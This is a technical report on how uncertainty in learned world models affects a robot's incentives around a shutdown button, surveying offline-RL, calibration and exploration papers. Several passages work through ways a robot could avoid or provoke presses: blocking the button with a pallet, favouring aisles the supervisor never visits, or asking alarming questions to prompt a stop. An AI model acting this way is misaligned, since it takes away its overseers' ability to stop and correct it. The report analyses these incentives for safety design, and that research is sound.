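| Counts | Number of records in a category | Yes, for signals and conditions that somebody listed |
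| Trained confidence probe | Expected accuracy, learned from past errors | Unclear, with no errors after presses to learn from |

### Signals that predict hallucinations

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) contains the fullest test of such signals on a world model. A hallucination here is a predicted video that looks plausible but differs from what really happens. Hansen and Wang argue that hallucinations occur mainly where coverage is poor.

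To check this they built MMBench2, a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking, navigation and arcade games. Its 65,600 episodes come with the recorded actions and rewards, and each task has a working simulator. Expert policies, random actions, noisy versions of the experts and people at a keyboard all supplied behaviour. Hansen and Wang trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten. They found three kinds of hallucination:

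- Perceptual: the part of the model that compresses and restores images alters the scene before any prediction begins. An unfamiliar maze can come back with the walls of a maze from the training data.
- Action-marginalised: the predicted future hardly depends on the action.
- Scene-diverging: the rollout contains an impossible event, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

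All three could affect a shutdown. The compressor might reconstruct a lit stop lamp as unlit, the model might predict the same outcome whether or not the robot brakes, or the imagined load might sink through the floor.

Hansen and Wang then propose three warning signals that require no labels and no further training. The round-trip residual is how much a predicted state changes when it is turned into an image and compressed again. Flow instability is how far the model's estimate of a finished frame moves between the steps it takes to refine that frame. Inter-seed variance is the spread among repeated predictions from different random starting points. Busy scenes inflate all three, so they divide each signal by the typical amount of motion.

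On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation with rollout accuracy of about 0.80 in absolute value. Hansen and Wang also scored the signals by AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a hallucinating case above a faithful one (0.5 is chance). A case counts as "action ignored" if shuffling the actions raises the prediction error by less than a tenth, and as "scene divergent" if the predicted video is no closer to the true video than a frozen copy of the last frame.

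| Signal | Action ignored | Scene divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

These scores are strong, but for divergent scenes the amount of motion alone does almost as well, and slightly better than the round-trip residual. The new signals help mainly with ignored actions. The bottom row shows that the number of frames recorded for a task predicts hallucination poorly, so hallucination must depend on which situations the frames cover.

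When failures are rare, even a signal with a high AUROC can raise far more false alarms than it catches failures. If the scores of faithful and hallucinating cases follow two bell curves of equal width, a signal with an AUROC of 0.94 that catches 90 per cent of the failures also flags about 18 per cent of everything else. In a million steps with 20 failures, it would catch 18 of them and raise about 180,000 false alarms.

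Coverage-aware sampling, their main remedy during training, draws batches evenly across tasks instead of across frames. The 20 largest tasks hold 26 per cent of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7 per cent, so this gives the small tasks far more weight. After 30,000 extra training steps for each of the two main parts of the model, shuffling the actions had a larger effect on the predictions (the ratio of errors rose by 0.29), rollouts became more accurate by 0.88 decibels, and all three warning signals fell. Some of this gain over the original model could come from the extra training, but comparing the variants with each other gives clearer evidence. With even sampling for the image compressor only, the ratio rose by just 0.02, so nearly all of the improvement in the use of actions came from even sampling for the dynamics model.

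They also used the round-trip residual to choose what to record next. Without further training, the model scored 0.276 on the ten unseen tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.325 after training on 50 episodes per task collected this way, and 0.362 after training on episodes from experts or human players. Training on 50 episodes per task in which the agent did nothing lowered the score to 0.163. Each score averages only three trials per task, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

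A designer could use the same sampling idea to draw presses as often as ordinary steps. This would give the logged presses more weight, but 20 presses repeated a thousand times still cover only 20 situations. The experiments also don't test a termination predictor, because the model has outputs for reward and actions but none for endings. Hansen and Wang say it is still unknown whether their findings apply to much larger models or real robots.

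*CaliBench* (2026) tests whether video models reproduce chance events, such as where a roulette ball lands, with the right frequencies. Six leading models, run on nine scenes with 32 videos for each, concentrated on a few of the possible outcomes. So if a stopped robot rolls back half the time on a certain ramp, 32 predicted videos could all show it standing still. Low inter-seed variance may therefore reflect this tendency rather than good evidence about the ramp.

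### Do the estimates survive distribution shift?

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty. They trained classifiers on images, text and advertising data, and distorted the test images in 16 ways at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling, which uses held-out data to adjust a network's confidence, worked well on ordinary test images and much less well on distorted ones. Ensembles did best under strong distortion, and five members gave most of the benefit of fifty. In the simplest experiment, which used images of digits, most methods were confidently wrong on inputs of an entirely different kind.

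Later tests have been less favorable to ensembles. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) finds that, in networks for data about connected items, ensemble members with different starting weights compute nearly the same function and keep agreeing under distribution shift even as their errors grow. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports epistemic estimates far below aleatoric ones in nearly all the models it tests, though the gap is smaller in ensembles. It also cites earlier findings that the problem worsens in larger networks. If that holds for world models, more capable ones could give less warning when they do not know what shutdown leads to.

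A method that detects one kind of shift well won't necessarily detect another. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) observes that distorted images, new categories, and near and distant datasets each separate differently from familiar data, so a detection score depends partly on which shift was chosen. A single uncertainty figure can also hide what the members disagree about. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compares two kinds of error on cases of severity grade 3. The members' disagreement was almost the same when the case was mistaken for grade 2 (0.027) as when it was mistaken for grade 0 (0.024), which is a far worse error. Splitting the figure by grade distinguished the two. A designer could likewise split the uncertainty about a stop into separate figures for a sliding load, a slipping brake and a blocked aisle.

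Conformal calibration gives a firmer guarantee, which holds even if the model is poor. The designer holds out some steps, measures the model's error on each, and finds the threshold that 95 per cent of these errors fall below (with a small correction for sample size). The error on a new step then falls below the threshold with at least 95 per cent probability. The proof requires the held-out steps and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Moving to a warehouse with ramps breaks this condition because the steps on ramps all come after the calibration, so the guarantee no longer applies.

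Even without a shift, the guarantee holds on average across steps. If 20 steps in a million are presses, the model can exceed the threshold on all 20 and coverage will fall by only 0.002 percentage points.

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) applies the method to agents that learn from a fixed log. The agent divides its ensemble disagreement by the conformal threshold and relies less on optimistic value estimates where the result is high. On nine simulated walking and hopping tasks, this raised the underlying method's average score from 81.6 to 85.2. The paper states that the threshold rescales the disagreement everywhere by the same factor and gives no guarantee for a particular state, and that coverage holds at the time of calibration but not throughout training. Rescaling also cannot help the robot with no recorded presses, because a disagreement of zero stays zero whatever the threshold. The experiments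 measured the agent's scores and did not test what happens to coverage once exchangeability fails.

### Ramps, quiet months and searching planners

Uncertainty estimates are most likely to detect a shift when it comes from new surroundings. A ramp changes the camera image and the tilt sensor's reading, so the ensemble members may disagree and a novelty detector may respond. This would happen even during ordinary driving, before anyone presses the button. The danger is that if the models keep training at the new site, the ramps will become familiar within days and the warning will fade before anyone has stopped the robot on one.

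When presses become more or less frequent, each input still resembles the training data. If the button is pressed hourly in testing and the model takes ten steps a second, the ensemble members learn a press probability of about 28 in a million per step. Their predictions still agree after months without a press, because they learned the same rate from the same log. Comparing the predicted and actual number of presses would reveal the error. After 150 hours without a press, the predicted probabilities would add up to 150 presses.

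A planner that optimises against its own model can defeat a detector that works well on average. If the model badly overrates 50 of 1,000 places in the warehouse and an ensemble flags 45 of those, only five errors go undetected, or one place in 200. But a planner that avoids flagged places and picks the highest predicted reward among the rest is likely to pick one of those five.

### A familiar aisle and an unfamiliar signal

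The fourth form of shift, a new kind of shutdown signal, is the hardest for these methods because the robot may have driven through the surrounding scene many times.

A robot with no microphone receives the same inputs when a supervisor shouts at it to stop as it does in ordinary driving. Every estimator computes its output from those inputs, so none can respond to the shout. If the signal arrives through an input that has always been constant, such as a flag for messages from a phone app, an estimator's response depends on random weights or on a prior that somebody chose, as with the log that has no presses.

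A signal that resembles something common may be even worse. A robot with a microphone records people talking all day, and the episode continues every time. From millions of such steps, the ensemble's members learn that speech has no bearing on whether an episode ends. When someone shouts an order to stop, they treat it as loud speech and confidently predict that the robot will keep driving, and training on more ordinary data strengthens their agreement.

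A designer can test in advance whether an estimator responds to a given signal. The designer compares the disagreement on a recorded state from an ordinary aisle with the disagreement on a copy in which only the signal is changed, so that the button is down, the app's flag is on, or the audio includes a shout. If the disagreement is the same for both, it cannot be used to detect ignorance about that signal. If it rises, the designer still has to check that the rise is large enough to be useful, which requires at least a few real stops for comparison.

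## What should the agent do with that uncertainty?

Suppose the estimator passes that test, and the warehouse robot's world model correctly assigns high uncertainty to what follows a button press. The planner still needs a rule for using this information. Most existing rules come from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed log and cannot experiment. These rules steer the agent away from whatever its model predicts poorly, so if the model predicts shutdown poorly, they steer the agent away from the button.

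### Penalties and halt states

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract points wherever the model is unreliable:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u is an upper limit on the model's error for action a in state s, and λ converts that error into points. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so no state is worth more than 100 points. If the model puts a fraction u of the probability on the wrong next states, its estimate of the next state's expected value is off by at most 100u, or 99u after discounting by one step. With λ set to 99, the penalised total never exceeds what the policy would actually earn.

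The guarantee requires that u never understate the true error. Yu and colleagues had no such estimate for neural networks, so they used the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicted and tuned λ by hand. The method still worked well in simulation. A robot learned to jump from a log that contained only running, with an average return of 4,017 points against 1,809 for the best episode in the log. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted the penalty for real robots, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula above as the generic one.

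*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), from the same year, draws a hard boundary instead. It counts an action as unknown if any two of four models' predictions of the next state differ by more than a threshold. In the planner's model, every unknown action leads to a halt state, which the agent can never leave and where it loses κ points per step. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the halt state is worth −100 points. Yu and colleagues argue for the softer version because it lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

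Both methods tolerate underestimating a plan's value, since at worst the agent passes up something good. This is reasonable for choosing between delivery routes, but it fails for a shutdown button, which the agent should neither seek nor avoid.

### A penalty of 20 points on shutdown

On the ramps, carrying on is worth 100 points and stopping is worth 5 on average, so the correct compensation is 95. Suppose the designer subtracts 20 points from the shutdown branch because the model is uncertain about it, which corresponds to a u of about 0.2 on a single step with λ = 99. The calculations below are illustrative.

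| Where the penalty applies | Compensation | Value of a press to the planner | What the robot really collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Planning only | 95 | 80 | 100 |
| Compensation only | 115 | 120 | 120 |
| Both | 115 | 100 | 120 |

If the penalty applies only in planning, the planner calculates 5 − 20 + 95 = 80 points for a press and 100 for carrying on, so the robot avoids the button. Parking a pallet in front of it loses 3 points, which is worthwhile once the chance of a press exceeds 15 per cent.

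If the penalty applies only when calculating the compensation, the compensation becomes 100 − (5 − 20) = 115 points, and a press is worth 115 + 5 = 120. With a 10 per cent chance of a press, the robot expects 102 points from ordinary work. If it can guarantee a press by giving up 3 points, it expects 117, so it does so. The compensation subtracts the value of shutdown, so pessimism about that value makes the compensation too large.

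The penalty cancels in the plan if it is applied in both places, just as a single model's errors cancel. But the robot actually collects 5 + 115 = 120 points after a press. A critic trained on realised returns would gradually learn this and give the robot a reason to seek the button.

MOReL's halt state makes the numbers more extreme. If the planner treats a press as unknown and values it at −100, the compensation of 95 raises that value only to −5. The robot would then gain by blocking the button whenever the chance of a press exceeded about 3 per cent. If only the compensation model used the halt state, it would set the compensation at 200, and a press would be worth 205.

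Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) provide evidence in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that pessimism alone can shape behaviour in this way. They trained offline agents on a simulated hopping robot with deliberately wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random, or the true reward with its sign reversed. The agents often did better than the policy that had collected the data, and they stayed upright for longer. Li and colleagues also prove that pessimistic algorithms, including MOPO and MOReL, give an agent an incentive to stay within the data over the long term.

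Li and colleagues' small grid example is close to the shutdown case. The agent should reach a key and avoid lava, and in the log, an episode ends if the agent touches the lava. The algorithm assigns the lowest value to episodes that end early, so the agent avoids the lava under all three wrong rewards. A log whose episodes end whenever a supervisor presses the stop button has the same form. Li and colleagues mostly welcome the effect, because logs tend to record sensible behaviour, but they warn that a bias in the data can also work against what the user wants. Their agents had no stop button and no compensation, so it is unknown how strong the effect would be in the shutdown case.

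Pessimism does have one advantage here, because it also discourages unfamiliar ways of interfering with the button. If the log contains no examples of a pallet parked in front of a button, a penalty of 20 lowers the plan to park one there from 97 points to 77, below the 98 that the robot expects from ordinary work with a 10 per cent chance of a press. Pessimism doesn't discourage interference that looks like ordinary work. The robot has driven down the far aisle thousands of times, so no penalty stops it from preferring that aisle as a way to avoid the supervisor, who never goes there.

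### Cutting rollouts short

A planner can also end a rollout as soon as the uncertainty passes a threshold, but it then has to assign a value to the rest of the rollout. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that counting nothing after the cut is the same as planning with a halt state worth 0. For shutdown, this imposes a penalty equal to the true value of a stop. On the ramps a stop is worth only 5 points, so the planner values a press at 95 instead of 100. On a flat floor, where every stop is clean and scores 60, the correct compensation is 40, and the planner values a press at 40 instead of 100.

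Truncation can still be essential to planning. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026), an already trained agent uses its learned model to replan at every step. The method pushes each imagined state slightly towards a worse one, so that the chosen action should still work if friction or weight changes. It truncates a rollout when the ensemble members' predictions differ too much. On a simulated robot arm under changed conditions, the full method did better than the unmodified agent, but without truncation it did worse than the unmodified agent. On a hopping robot, model errors grew rapidly in rollouts longer than 70 steps, so Herremans and colleagues limited rollouts to 40 steps.

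The same work suggests a risk for shutdown. In the hopping simulator, an episode that ends has a value of 0 from then on. Pushing imagined states towards lower values therefore pushes them towards endings, and the planner chooses actions that avoid those endings. Herremans and colleagues were concerned with falls, but if a designer recorded a press of the shutdown button as an ordinary ending, the planner would guard against presses in the same way.

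*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) instead uses truncation to train the world model itself. The model learns by predicting many steps ahead from its own predictions. Early in training, these rollouts are mostly error, so the method ends them when the predictions from five heads differ too much, and trains only on the steps before the cut. On data from a simulated four-legged robot, it reached the accuracy of fixed 32-step rollouts with 72 per cent fewer rollout steps. Its final error over 160 steps was 0.389, compared with 0.429 for the fixed rollouts.

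Zymla and colleagues replayed the same schedule of rollout lengths without using the uncertainty, and the model was just as accurate. The gain therefore came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them, not from avoiding particular uncertain states. This gives little reason to expect better predictions of shutdown. The method sets one length for a whole batch, so a single press would hardly affect it. If a designer applied the rule to each rollout separately, it could end a training rollout at the press, where the model most needs training.

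Zymla and colleagues also tested MOPO's penalty with their model. Raising λ narrowed the gap between the policy's imagined reward and its reward in the simulator, but lowered the imagined reward. They saw no clear difference in policy training between the truncated and fixed-length world models.

### Averaging over plausible models

If several models fit the log, the agent can plan for all of them without subtracting anything. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, train ten models and give each one a weight:

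weight of model T ∝ exp(−β · F(T))

F(T) is the average squared gap between the critic's value for an action and the value under model T, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next states that T predicts. A larger β concentrates the weight on the best-fitting models. The method samples models according to these weights to generate imagined steps. A separate term keeps the policy close to the logged behaviour.

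The method averaged 91.2 on 18 standard datasets from simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The next best method averaged 88.2, and MOReL averaged 65.1. Weighting all ten models equally lowered scores by between 1.7 and 68.1 per cent, depending on the dataset. The models consistently predicted higher returns than the agent obtained. The policy still improved, but a compensation calculated from inflated predictions could be the wrong size.

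Averaging leaves the robot indifferent if the compensation and the plan use the same average. Suppose half the models estimate the value of a stop at 60 points and half at 5. With equal weights the average is 32.5, so the compensation is 67.5, for a total of 100. If training later shifts 90 per cent of the weight to the optimistic models, the planner's average rises to 54.5, and a press is worth 122 points unless the designer recalculates the compensation.

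Such a shift could happen without any new evidence about shutdown. The weights depend on how well each model agrees with the critic on a batch of states and actions. If the batch contains no presses, a model can gain weight because it predicts ordinary driving well, even if it predicts shutdown poorly. In the setting that Lin and colleagues recommend, the weights were sometimes so uneven that the ten models counted as only 1.3 models. The robot's average over plausible shutdowns would then be close to a single model's prediction.

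### Rewarding the unknown

When an agent can collect new data, designers often reward uncertainty instead of penalizing it. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that earns a bonus equal to the disagreement among five small models. It searches imagined rollouts for states where it expects the models to disagree, so it can seek out states it has never visited. It explored without any task reward, and policies trained in the resulting world model performed nearly as well as an agent trained with the rewards. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses the same kind of bonus to train a world model for driving.

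If shutdown is where the models disagree most, this bonus rewards the robot for causing a press. With a bonus of 20 points and the correct compensation of 95, a press is worth 5 + 95 + 20 = 120 points to the planner. The designer could subtract the bonus from the compensation, lowering it to 75. That would restore indifference but also remove the robot's reason to explore shutdown.

Sekar and colleagues explain that the bonus shrinks once the agent has visited a state and the models have trained on it. But if the recording stops at the press, the models receive no data on what follows. Their disagreement about the load and the brake would remain, and the robot would still have a reason to cause another press. An agent that receives only bonuses might instead avoid shutdown, because it would lose all the bonuses still available elsewhere. Sekar and colleagues' episodes always lasted 1,000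 steps, so their experiments do not show which effect would be stronger.

### Asking a person

The robot could also respond to its uncertainty without adding or subtracting points. None of the work above tests these responses with a stop button, so the arguments from here on are this report's own.

Before driving up a ramp, the robot could ask the supervisor what would happen if somebody stopped it there. The supervisor may know that the brake slips on slopes, and the answer could replace the model's guess in both the compensation and the plan. Replacing the guess in only one of them would create the mismatch that made the robot park a pallet in front of the button.

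The main drawback of asking the supervisor is that it takes up their attention. A warning signal that flags 18 per cent of ordinary steps, as in the earlier example, would prompt nearly two questions a second. The designer would have to group the questions, perhaps so that the agent asks once for each new site or type of load. This assumes that the designer knows which differences matter and that the supervisor knows the answers, but a supervisor who has never seen the robot stop on a ramp with a full load may be guessing too.

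An indifferent robot has no more reason to ask than to practise stopping, so the designer must make asking a fixed rule. The robot's planner may then learn to avoid places where the rule applies, because the robot loses points while waiting for an answer. Orseau and Armstrong's method for handling interruptions could help, since it lets an agent learn as though it would not have to wait again.

Alarming questions can also worry the supervisor and make them more likely to press the button, so a robot with too large a compensation could gain by asking them. Fixing the wording of the questions would limit this, but the robot could still choose when to drive into a situation that triggers one.

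### Refusing plans that depend on the shutdown branch

Under another rule, the robot checks whether uncertainty about shutdown would change its choice. It scores each plan using the lowest and highest plausible values of a shutdown. If the same plan scores highest throughout the range, the robot proceeds with it. If the top plan changes, the robot does not base its choice on the shutdown branch.

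Suppose a stop could be worth anything from 0 to 60 points and the compensation is still 40 from the flat floor. With a 10 per cent chance of a press, direct delivery scores

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (V_S + 40) = 94 + 0.1 · V_S

This lies between 94 and 100 points. Blocking the button scores 97 whatever a stop is worth, because it prevents the press. Blocking is therefore better if V_S is below 30 and worse if it is above 30, so the rule applies.

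The robot now needs another way to choose. It could stand still and wait for instructions, but it might have to do so often. If two routes differ by one percentage point in their chance of a press, a 60-point range for V_S can change the difference between their scores by up to 0.6 points. That could easily reverse the ranking of two routes that save similar amounts of time.

Alternatively, the robot could pick the plan that would be best if nobody were going to press the button. Direct delivery would then score 100 and blocking 97, so the robot would deliver. According to the result by Soares and colleagues, a perfectly indifferent agent would make the same choice. The appeal of this fallback raises the question of why the robot shouldn't always plan this way. Holtman's counterfactual planning, in which the agent plans in an altered world model, comes close to that.

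Under the fallback, the robot plans as though nobody will press the button, so it does not lower its fork before an expected stop or repair a worn brake. It still needs a good shutdown policy for when somebody does press the button. The check assumes that the range for V_S includes the true value and that the robot can estimate how each plan changes the chance of a press. If the termination predictor assigns a press a probability near zero under every plan, the range hardly affects the scores, and the check does not detect that the robot's choice depends on V_S.

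### An interval for the compensation

The designer can calculate a range for the compensation instead of a single estimate. If carrying on is worth 100 points and a stop is worth between 0 and 60, the correct compensation is between 40 and 100. But the robot can receive only one amount, and no single amount makes it indifferent between carrying on and stopping for every possible value of a stop. Choosing the midpoint, 70, limits the error to 30 points in either direction.

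The lower end is better justified when presses are rare. A payment of 40 never makes a press worth more than 100 points, so the robot never gains by provoking one. It may still gain by preventing one, but too little to matter while a press is unlikely. On the ramps, where a press would bring 55 points less than carrying on, giving up 3 points for the pallet is worthwhile only if the chance of a press exceeds about 5.5 per cent.

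That condition fails when the supervisor is about to press the button. If the robot sees the supervisor reaching for it and puts the chance of a press at 90 per cent, the robot gains nearly 50 points by preventing the press. Using the lower end therefore protects against a robot that provokes presses during quiet months, but not against one that notices a press coming and can still prevent it. It would be safer if nothing the robot could do in the last few seconds affected the button.

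The choice of value within the interval matters only when the planner and the compensation can use different values for a stop, because a shared value cancels out.

The interval also has to come from somewhere. Yu and colleagues note that intervals with strong guarantees are hard to construct for learned models. Kidambi and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on a policy's true value, but these are least useful for shutdown. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.99, and the model is perfect wherever it counts as known. The interval then has a width of

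200 · E[γ^T]

where T is the number of steps before the agent first takes an unknown action. If that happens after 500 steps, the width is about 1.3 points. After 100 steps it is about 73. A press leads into unknown territory at once, so T is 0 and the width is 200, which is the whole range of possible values. Small errors in the known region also add up. If the predicted probabilities there can be off by 0.001, the bounds widen by almost 20 points on each side.

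The designers' scoring scale gives a narrower interval without any model, from 0 for a botched stop to 60 for a clean one. A few records can narrow it further. If all ten recorded stops on ramps were clean, the 95 per cent bound on the rate of botched stops raises the interval's lower end to about 44 points. This assumes that the recorded stops are independent and resemble future ones, which is doubtful when supervisors stop the agent mainly after something has gone wrong.

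A better algorithm cannot fully replace the missing records. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in some environments every method that learns only from the log falls short of the best policy, and the gap grows with how often the best policy needs actions missing from the log. The robot's designers can choose how to act on a wide interval, but they need records of more stops to narrow it.

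## How can missing shutdown data be supplied?

The easiest way to get new records is to record shutdowns that already happen. If the warehouse robot's log ends when the power goes off, a small recorder with its own battery can keep logging the tilt, the wheels and the height of the fork, and a camera on the wall can film the aisle. Each shutdown then gives the world model a few hundred steps of data that show whether the brake held and where the load went. In a simulator, the designer only has to keep the physics running after a shutdown instead of resetting the scene.

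Somebody has to decide how long to keep recording after the robot stops, because some consequences take longer to appear than others. A brake may slip within seconds, but a colleague may trip over an abandoned parcel an hour later. The log should also record who or what stopped the robot, so that a button press is not mistaken for a flat battery.

### Pressing the button at random

Even with full recordings, twenty presses are a small sample, and supervisors mostly press the button when something is already going wrong. Random presses remove this selection bias. At every step, a scheduler presses the button with a probability e that the designers have chosen for that kind of state, and the log records e with the state and the score of the stop. The scheduler doesn't respond to problems missing from the recorded state, such as the smell of a burning motor, so hidden trouble is no more common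 at its presses than at other steps of the same kind.

The inverse-probability estimator turns these records into the average value of a stop over all the steps the robot drives:

estimate of V_S = (1/n) Σ_i A_i · Y_i / e_i

Here n is the number of steps, A_i is 1 if the scheduler pressed at step i and 0 otherwise, and Y_i is the score of the stop. A press that had a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000 steps. The estimate is right on average because A_i equals 1 with probability e_i, which cancels the e_i in the denominator.

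Suppose a clean stop scores 10 points and a botched one 0, and stops are clean 95 per cent of the time in ordinary driving but only half the time with a tilting load. Loads tilt on only 1 per cent of steps, so the designers press the stop button more often on those steps, at a rate of 1 in 100 compared with 1 in 10,000 otherwise. A million steps then give about 99 presses in ordinary driving and 100 with a tilting load. The plain average score for these presses is about 7.2 points. Weighting each press by the inverse of its probability gives an estimate of 9.455, which is the true average over all steps.

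This estimator has very high variance when presses are rare. With one press in 50,000 steps and a true value of 9.5 points, an estimate from a million steps has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Much of this comes from chance variation in the number of presses. If the scheduler presses 26 times instead of the expected 20 and every stop is clean, the formula gives 13 points, more than any stop can score. Dividing by the sum of the weights, Σ A_i / e_i, instead of by n corrects for this variation. When e is constant, the result is the average score of the recorded stops, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.5 points.

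Uneven probabilities still make estimates less precise. In the example with tilting loads, the 199 presses give an estimate of the overall average about as precise as 101 equally weighted presses would. The extra presses are useful for a model that takes the load into account. That model needs no weights, because the presses are already random within each kind of state.

Random presses also take up time. At ten steps a second, one press in 50,000 steps is about one every 83 minutes, and if each stop and restart takes five minutes, the robot loses about 6 per cent of its working day. More seriously, no sensible designer would let the scheduler press while the robot holds a heavy load above someone's head. In those states e is 0, so no weighting can recover the value of a stop.

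Supervisors' presses are still useful. Random presses show what the button does under ordinary conditions, but a supervisor may press it when the motor is on fire, which makes the stop go worse. A planner that has to predict real stops needs records of both kinds of press, labeled by type.

### More presses in a simulator

In a simulator a falling load hurts nobody, and designers can make presses as common as they like. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) studied this approach in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. They assume a simulator in which the designer can raise the probability of a rare event, and they correct for the change with importance sampling. This gives each simulated step a weight equal to its real probability divided by its simulated one. If the real chance of a press is q and the simulated chance is q′, the weights are

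q / q′ for a step with a press

(1 − q) / (1 − q′) for a step without one

If the simulated rate of shutdown-button presses is raised from 1 in 10,000 steps to 1 in 100, each step with a press gets a weight of 0.01 and each step without one gets a weight of about 1.01. A simulation of 100,000 steps then contains about 1,000 presses instead of 10, so the random error in their estimated contribution to the robot's score falls from roughly 32 per cent to 3 per cent.

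Raising the rate of presses too far can make the estimates less reliable. A method that updates its estimates one step at a time uses only that step's weight, but a method that scores whole rollouts has to multiply the weights of all their steps. If half of all steps have a press, a 100-step rollout without one has a weight of about 10^30 and occurs about once in 10^30 rollouts. If 1 step in 100 has a press, the same rollout has a weight of only 2.7.

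The rare events in Frank, Mannor and Precup's work happen regardless of what the agent does, but a robot can make a press of the stop button less likely by parking a pallet in front of it. The weights would therefore have to use the real probability of a press after each action, which the log covers poorly. The value of a stop in a given state does not need this correction, because the compensation does not weight that value by the probability of a press.

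### Turning a raised rate back into a probability

A designer with no simulator can make the logged presses count for more, either with class weights like those Kim used for Atari endings or with oversampling, which draws the rare examples more often. On average, both methods push the network in the same direction, but class weights concentrate the effect in a few batches. If 1 step in 10,000 is a press and each batch has 256 steps, only about one batch in 40 contains a press, and a class weight of 10,000 makes the update from that batch very large. Oversampling spreads the same emphasis over all the batches.

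Either way, the designer has to convert the termination predictor's output back into a real probability. The earlier formula for class weights has an equivalent in odds, p/(1 − p), that covers both methods. If presses make up a share π of real steps and a share ρ of the training examples, then

real odds = predicted odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [ρ / (1 − ρ)]

Suppose presses really make up 1 in 10,000 examples, and oversampling raises their share to one half. A prediction of 0.9 has odds of 9, and the correction divides those odds by 9,999. The corrected probability is about 0.0009, which is still nine times the average rate.

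The same formula helps when presses become rarer after deployment. If supervisors press once in a million steps, the designer enters that rate as the new π, and a predicted press probability of 0.9 becomes about 9 in a million. This works only if the situations in which people press look the same as before, and so do the situations in which they don't.

Another way to reuse recorded endings is to predict further ahead. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) presents a world model, built on DreamerV3, that predicts reward and continuation over several steps. With a five-step horizon, one press could supply a training target for five earlier steps.

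None of these methods adds information about what happens after a press. If 18 of 20 recorded stops were clean, the estimated rate of 90 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Copying each stop a thousand times leaves that uncertainty unchanged, although software that treats the copies as independent would report a standard error of 0.2 points. If none of the 20 stops happened on a ramp, weighting them differently cannot show how a ramp affects the outcome.

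### Altered replays of the same moment

Getting new information about shutdowns requires new stops, and work on robot arms gives some evidence about which new records are worth collecting. Xu and colleagues proved that a predictor can ignore the action when its log contains only one action per situation. They built a repair method called CureWM to supply the missing contrasts between actions.

CureWM starts from a recorded success, such as an arm picking up a cup and putting it down elsewhere. It keeps the actions unchanged up to a chosen moment, then alters the rest at several levels of severity, for instance by weakening the grip or releasing the cup early. A simulator or a real arm runs each altered sequence from the original starting position, and the outcome determines whether it counts as a failure. Xu and colleagues keep both the successful and the failed replays. They then continue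 training a released world model on these replays and its original data, without changing its architecture or loss.

The largest test used LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks in four suites, and a model that predicts a value for each action sequence. The new training data were 242 failures and 580 successes, all from the LIBERO-Goal suite. The test on that suite used another 484 failures and 1,196 successes. In the table, optimism is the share of failures with a predicted value above 0.5, and false alarms are successes with a value of 0.5 or less. AUROC here measures how well the model ranks successes above failures. The first figure in each cell is for a model with the same amount of extra training on the official data alone, and the second is for CureWM.

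| Suite | Optimism | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80% → 30% | 0.50 → 0.74 | 31% → 38% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% → 48% | 0.52 → 0.63 | 36% → 35% |
| LIBERO-Object | 54% → 37% | 0.47 → 0.59 | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.48 → 0.49 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the model's ability to tell failures from successes improved from chance to a useful level, but false alarms also increased. The 30 per cent figure is from the best of four training runs, which averaged 38 per cent. Most of the demonstrations used to build the test also appear in the official training data. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations outside that data. Optimism on those 53 fell from 28 to 11 per cent, but they came from only three demonstrations.

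The last row shows that measuring optimism alone can be misleading. The model appears to have almost no optimism on LIBERO-10 only because it gives nearly every action a low value, including the ones that work.

The improvement also varied by type of failure. For a weak grip, AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86, while for unsteady contact it stayed at about 0.5. For a tilted wrist it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but false alarms nearly doubled, from 35 to 68 per cent. When Xu and colleagues left tilted wrists out of the new training data, optimism about them fell slightly on one group of failures but rose from 58 to 70 per cent on another. If the same holds for shutdown, training a model on sliding loads may do little to improve its predictions about slipping brakes.

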